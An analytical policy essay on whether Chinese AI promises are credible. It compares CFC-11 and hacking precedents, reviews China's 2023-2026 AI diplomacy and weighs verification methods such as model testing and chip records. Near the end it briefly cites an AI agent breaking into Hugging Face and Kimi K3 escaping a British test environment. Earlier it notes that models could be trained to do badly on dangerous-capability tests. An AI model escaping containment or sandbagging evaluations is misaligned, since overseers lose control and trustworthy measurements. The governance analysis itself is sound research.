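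Nine months later the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for the Chinese state. It found 262 break-ins over nearly three and a half years, 182 of them in the United States. It recorded more than 70 in April 2014 alone, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of break-ins fell by 90% in the two years to mid-2016, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that some American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

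The promise does not explain the decline well, because FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The hacking also continued afterwards, and 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye concluded that the agreement had made only a small difference, as The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) reports. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, also warned against reading the figures as proof that the deal was working.

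The American government later decided that China was not keeping the promise. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government was still conducting and supporting the hacking of American companies. That December, prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. They said that part of the theft was a campaign, begun in about 2014, to hack firms that manage other companies' networks. China denied the accusations. Neither document is neutral, since the Trade Representative's report made the case for tariffs and the indictment gives only the prosecution's side.

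### Why did the break-ins decline?

American pressure explains the timing better than the promise does. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military hackers, and the decline began within months. John Carlin, who oversaw the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to that case in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. SecurityWeek adds that activity fell more sharply just before the two presidents met, when Washington was reportedly preparing sanctions. Xi may have promised to stop commercial hacking that his government had already decided to cut back.

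FireEye also gave weight to changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the military and bringing its hacking under central control, which would have made it harder for officers to steal secrets on the side for favoured companies. The first of the two American prosecutions named army officers and the second named men linked to a civilian intelligence ministry, which fits the idea that the work then moved elsewhere. But two cases chosen by prosecutors are weak evidence of how a government divides its spying.

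FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so its count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. The groups it still saw had become more selective. If the prosecutors' dates are right, hackers kept breaking in through network-management companies during the years when the figures looked best. Victims are less likely to notice an intruder who comes in through a trusted supplier.

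These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. The case that the promise caused the decline is the weakest of the three, though the promise may have made the decline last a year or two longer. Records of what each group was told to steal would show whether China dropped commercial targets while continuing other spying, but only the Chinese government has those records.

### Which case does AI resemble?

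| | CFC-11 | Commercial hacking | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break the promise | Small private factories | State agencies and people working for them | A few large companies, and the state itself |
| What outsiders can detect | Gas that crosses borders | Traces on victims' computers, which China can disown | Behaviour of released models; much less about training and internal use |
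| What Beijing gains from a breach | Very little | Foreign technology | Possibly a lead in a strategic industry |
| What compliance brings | Foreign funding and a good reputation | Relief from threatened sanctions | Depends on the agreement |

Beijing had strong reasons to stop the CFC-11 trade once others had exposed it. China had received more than any other country from the treaty's fund for developing countries, and in July 2018 Japan warned that it might be difficult to keep paying at the same level if illegal production continued. The government gave up little by enforcing the ban, since the offenders were minor firms making cheap foam. To stop commercial hacking, it would have had to restrain its own agencies and give up secrets it wanted. It could also deny breaking its promise on hacking more plausibly, because no instrument can detect who ordered a hack.

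A promise about released AI models would most resemble the CFC-11 case. Private companies develop the models, Beijing has strong powers over those companies, and foreigners can test the released models, as the American and British institutes did with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. Enforcement should be easier than it was for CFC-11, because the leading AI developers, unlike the foam makers, are few and well known.

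Limits on training, internal testing or military use would be closer to the hacking case, because an unreleased model emits nothing that instruments abroad could detect, and the government may want the capability that the promise restricts. An agreement that relied on developers' own reports could also leave the same kind of unexplained gap as HFC-23 reporting did, without any air samples to reveal it.

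Because the two cases differ in all these ways at once, they cannot show which difference matters most. The CFC-11 breach might have ended just as quickly if state-owned factories had been responsible, or continued for years if the gas had been harder to trace. The choice of cases is also skewed towards detected breaches. It leaves out any promises that China broke without being noticed and the many routine ones it may have kept.

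## Chinese promises in international AI talks

China's promises about AI are much vaguer than the ones it made about CFC-11 and commercial hacking. Between 2023 and 2026 it joined a declaration of shared concern, made a statement about nuclear weapons, helped found an international organisation, and agreed with the United States on a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Under the terms published so far, China could keep all these promises without any Chinese company changing a model.

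### What China has agreed to

| Date | What China agreed to | Legal status | Do the accounts differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: identify shared AI risks and develop national policies on them | Political declaration | No; one common text |
| November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement, not a treaty | No; both governments published the point |
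| July 2026 | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization | International agreement, which China ratified on 6 November | No; one common text |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Political understanding, announced separately by each side | Yes, on the name and the timing |
| November 2026 | No joint wording from the Shenzhen talks | Spoken remarks and separate accounts | Yes, on whether the leaders agreed anything about military AI |

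China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The governments promised only to study shared risks and develop policies, which could differ by country. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China backed state involvement in testing new models. China also attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join its ministerial statement, which dealt with thresholds for severe risks.

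Two weeks after Bletchley, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to a Carnegie Endowment comparison at the time, the White House described talks to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while China listed AI alongside other subjects for cooperation, such as counter-narcotics. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

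The nuclear statement followed that November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to Geopolitechs, it was the first time the leaders of both countries had confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. The short statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not AI that detects an incoming attack or advises the person deciding. Neither government offered a way to check the other's systems.

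The World AI Cooperation Organization has the firmest legal basis of the five. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it, and that the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries. China proposed the organisation and will host it, so it gave up little by joining.

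Talks with the United States resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry described the dialogue's purpose as promoting AI's development and improving its governance for everyone's benefit, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals.

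During a state visit to Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version refers to "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use this term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese list uses "AI" and doesn't mention such an agreement.

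The two texts also differ slightly on timing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text as promising it "in November 2026". Both versions have a more serious gap. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what one government would have to tell the other.

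Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed much more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, which is one leader's proposal, not a joint decision.

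Bessent may have accurately described a private understanding or overstated a general remark about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing publishes its own wording, other governments have little basis for holding it to a commitment.

### Who speaks for China

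China has sent different negotiators to almost every round. A vice-minister from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) represented it at Bletchley. In Geneva, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and the MIIT. The United States sent some of its most technical AI officials to discuss safety, and Singer and Sheehan report that the talks stalled because the Chinese diplomats had different priorities. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady its relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks.

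By September 2026 AI had moved into the trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes that month's exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side in Geneva, but in 2026 the Treasury Secretary pressed for the incident channel. Trade negotiators can offer each other more than diplomats can, such as lower tariffs or access to chips, but they are also more likely to give up a safety promise in return.

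At the United Nations, the foreign ministry usually speaks for China. The ministry's senior official for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. Officials had used the same cautious wording at home for months.

Scientists have a separate channel, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. Foreign institutes can discuss test methods with the association, but it does not approve chatbots or punish companies. The British and American institutes don't license models either, but they are government bodies.

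None of these representatives can bind the agencies that regulate AI companies. The foreign ministry has not signed any of the five binding AI rules, and it cannot give orders to the CAC or the MIIT. Wang Yi has more influence than an ordinary minister because he also sits on the Politburo, but the CAC does not report to him.

To carry out a promise to Washington, Xi, the Politburo or the State Council therefore has to assign the work, and an agency such as the CAC then has to turn the promise into a rule. Promises on military AI would take a different route, because the armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The CAC could not carry out the understanding that Bessent described.

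### Four conditions for a believable promise

A government may break a promise because it wants to or because it cannot control the people who would have to keep it. Four conditions cover both possibilities:

- China's leaders must gain more from keeping the promise than from breaking it.
- Whoever makes the promise must have authority over the agencies and companies involved, or the backing of someone who does.
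- Chinese regulators must be able to detect breaches at home.
- Outsiders must be able to see enough to tell whether China is complying.

A simple example shows how the first and last conditions work together. Suppose a government would gain 3 units from breaking a promise and lose 10 units in sanctions and trust if it were caught. Breaking the promise is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 3 in 10. A promise can therefore become believable if the gain from breaking it shrinks, the punishment becomes heavier or detection becomes more likely.

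The calculation treats China as a single actor, so it also needs the other two conditions. The leadership's preference for keeping the promise matters little if a company or a province can break it unnoticed. The small foam makers, for example, switched back to CFC-11 without asking Beijing.

### A promise to test models before release

China could promise to test every leading model for its ability to help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that fails.

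China's leaders have fairly good reasons to keep a promise to test models before release. A criminal could use a dangerous Chinese model inside China, and the state already requires companies to get approval before launching chatbots. But if a test delayed a company like DeepSeek by two months while American rivals released new models, the NDRC and the MIIT would probably object.

The CAC can already refuse to approve a public chatbot, so China could carry out much of the promise with only a department rule and a standard with suitable tests. The main gap is open models, since a developer may not need approval to post one online. The promise would have to cover publishing model files as well as launching a service. The agencies would also have to decide who runs the tests, and they disagree about which dangers matter most.

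Detection at home would be partly in place, because provincial offices already receive test accounts with the filters switched off. But the officials who check whether a chatbot refuses questions about separatism are unlikely to know whether its advice would help someone grow a virus. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has run tests of that kind, so China has some of the expertise outside its regulators. The CAC would also have to stop relying on test questions that companies write for themselves.

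Foreigners could learn a good deal by testing any released model and trying to remove the safeguards from open ones. But they would see only how a model behaves, not how it was tested before release. If a model readily explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, either nobody tested it properly or somebody did and released it anyway, while a model that behaves well may never have been tested.

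A promise about results would be easier to check than a promise about procedure. China could promise that no released model will score above an agreed level on an agreed set of dangerous tasks, and any government with a laboratory could repeat the test. The two sides would have to keep some tasks secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to do badly on them.

### A promise to limit training or internal use

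Hypothetically, China could promise that no developer will train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, or use such a model for its own AI research, without first notifying an international body.

China's leaders have a much weaker interest in limiting how capable models become. Chinese officials have dismissed American calls for a slowdown, and a powerful model is useful to a company or an army even if it is never released to the public. A limit that bound the United States equally could still appeal to them, since Trump and Bessent both describe China as well behind, and a country that is behind can catch up while the leader pauses. The appeal depends on where the limit is set. A limit just above the best American model would leave China room to draw level, while one just above the best Chinese model would require it to stay second.

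No agency clearly has the authority to enforce such a limit. The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so the CAC's approval system would not cover them. The NDRC, the MIIT and many local governments promote computing centres, and the military runs its own programmes. The Party leadership could order all of them to comply, but China would probably need a new law or State Council regulation before an official could inspect a training run unrelated to a public service.

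Chinese officials could easily find the large data centres, since each one needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity. They would find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. A company with 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would have a combined rate of 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the limit in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The same chips could spend those 58 days answering ordinary users' questions, and the two activities look much alike from outside the building. A company could also divide the work among several sites or rent chips abroad. Internal use is even harder to check, because an inspector would have to read the company's own records of what its staff asked the model to do.

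Foreign governments would see even less, because satellites can show a building's size and cooling equipment but not the length or purpose of a training run. In terms of the earlier calculation, a breach now brings a larger gain with less chance of being caught. A promise of this kind without verification would not be believable from China or, for much the same reasons, from the United States.

### Slow bargaining, fast orders and two-level games

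If many agencies have to agree before China can promise anything, its promises should come slowly and in vague terms. The Geneva talks fit this pattern. China's delegation included five ministries and agencies, and there was nothing concrete to announce afterwards. In July 2024, a major Party meeting called for an AI safety supervision system, but Singer and Sheehan found no clear sign of a government-linked AI safety institution months later. In 2026, China still had not set out a public agenda for the renewed dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The centre warns that the United States was therefore shaping many of the proposed topics.

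Vague wording has other causes, however. Geopolitechs notes that Washington also avoided words like "rules" and "standards" in 2024. The Bletchley Declaration had to suit 28 countries. A Chinese delegation may also keep quiet about its aims for tactical reasons, even when China's ministries agree with each other.

The opposite argument is that China can act very quickly once the leadership cares. The legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement 113 days after Wang Yi signed it. Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) says that senior lawmakers reviewed the draft decision on 4 November. The legislature voted two days later. By contrast, the national AI law has been on official plans since June 2023. Lawmakers also removed the MIIT minister at the session where they ratified the agreement. Xinhua gives no reason, but the removal is a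 reminder that no ministry can resist the leadership for long.

The speed of ratification is weak evidence of how fast China would carry out harder promises, because the agreement took nothing away from any agency. The CFC-11 inspections are better evidence, but they involved an industry the leadership was willing to sacrifice. Nobody yet knows how fast China would carry out an AI promise that cost its leading companies money.

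A third argument comes from the American political scientist Robert Putnam, who in 1988 described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a negotiator bargains with both a foreign government and domestic groups. He called the deals that the domestic side would accept its "win-set". Suppose Washington asks China to report AI incidents, test AI systems before release and admit foreign inspectors to data centres. The MIIT might accept reporting and testing, but the Ministry of State Security might accept only reporting. China's win-set would then include only reporting, and a Chinese negotiator would have an honest reason to refuse the rest.

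Putnam saw risks in a small win-set as well as advantages. It makes talks more likely to fail, and a negotiator may sign a deal that people at home then refuse to carry out. He called the second outcome "involuntary defection", to distinguish it from a deliberate breach. The foreign ministry would face that risk if it promised tests that the CAC had never agreed to run.

This suggests that domestic constraints can make a promise more believable. A promise that only Xi wanted would be easier to make, but also easier to drop. If the security ministry and the NDRC have both accepted a system of tests, they have less reason to obstruct it, and changing course later would mean reopening the whole bargain.

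The idea works less well for China than for a democracy. Chinese agencies cannot take the leadership to court or vote it down, so needing their consent restrains Xi only as far as he wishes. Foreign negotiators also cannot see the arguments inside the system. When a Chinese diplomat claims that the security ministry will never accept something, the claim may be true or it may be a bargaining tactic. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment advised Washington to follow the domestic politics of AI among China's agencies, which would help it guess whether such claims are true. Constraints help most when they are public. A Chinese rule implementing a promise, signed by the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT, would be much more convincing than another pledge in a summit statement.

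### How reliable are American promises?

Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt American commitments. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden, but in February 2025, under Trump, it declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, which China signed. The United States has made similar reversals on other issues. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal that President Barack Obama had made, and the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice.

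American policy has also shifted within a single presidency. In May 2026 Trump said it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, though he wanted some. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in September American officials were discussing guardrails with China while Trump rejected them in public. At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). The United States tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) lists the new limits and the changing politics in Washington among the threats to the US-China truce.

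Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so the country has avoided reversals of this kind, but its AI policy has still swung between control and growth several times under him. The two countries also tend to break promises in different ways. American presidents usually announce that they are leaving an agreement, so other governments know it no longer binds the United States. China denied that it was still hacking companies, and other governments spent years establishing the facts.

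A treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate would make an American promise harder to reverse, though the Senate seldom approves treaties on disputed subjects. The September understandings have no such protection. *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from an American security institute (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), stresses that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Either leader could let the dialogue lapse by not scheduling the next meeting.

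### Checking whether China complies

When neither side trusts the other, checks can partly make up for the lack of trust. The table lists the main proposals for such checks and what each would require of China.

| Proposal | What it could reveal | What Chinese institutions would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tests of released models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Nothing for open models; allow access to closed ones |
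| Independent assessors | Whether a company ran the promised tests | License the assessors and let them share findings abroad |
| Incident notices | Escapes and serious misuse | Make companies report quickly, and authorise one office to tell Washington |
| Interviews and protection for whistle-blowers | Hidden projects and skipped tests | Exempt staff from secrecy rules when they speak to inspectors |
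| Records from AI chips | Undeclared training runs | List all advanced chips and admit inspectors to data centres |

China's AI standards provide some basis for independent assessment. They let developers hire outside firms to assess safety and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models, The Straits Times reports. But China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated. An assessor chosen and paid by the developer would do little to reassure a foreign government unless the assessor could publish bad results without losing its licence.

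The proposals for limits on training are more demanding. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each advanced chip occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of every training run, including the data and settings. An inspector would later choose some chips at random and ask the developer to repeat small parts of a run to show that the log accounts for the records on those chips. A record that matched no declared run would be evidence of secret training.

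Inspectors could reduce the work by checking a random sample of chips. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips in a violation, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips would include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An inspector who checked 300 chips would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. This holds only if the records are genuine and the list of chips is complete. China makes its own AI chips and has obtained others despite export controls, so the list would be the hardest part for outsiders to trust.

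In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommended using several independent methods at once to detect cheating, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They described six methods: one built into chips, two that rely on separate devices attached to the chips, and three that rely on people, such as whistle-blower programmes. They cautioned that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

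Inspection methods that rely on people, such as interviews, may be harder to introduce in China than those that rely on machines. The counter-espionage law covers documents and data connected with national security, so an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden training run could face prison. For interviews to work, the Ministry of State Security would have to accept that some secrets could legally reach foreigners, which it has less reason to want than any other agency.

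Incident notices would require the least, and the two governments have already agreed on a channel for them. China would still have to decide who may use it. If a model escaped from a company's test environment, the company might first tell the CAC, the MIIT or its provincial government, while the foreign ministry handled the call to Washington. The Interim Measures would not require the company to report such an escape. Tsinghua CISS cites the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face as a reason regular communication has become more important. The two governments could base a drill on that case, or on Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment, in which each side shows whom it would call, how soon and with what information.
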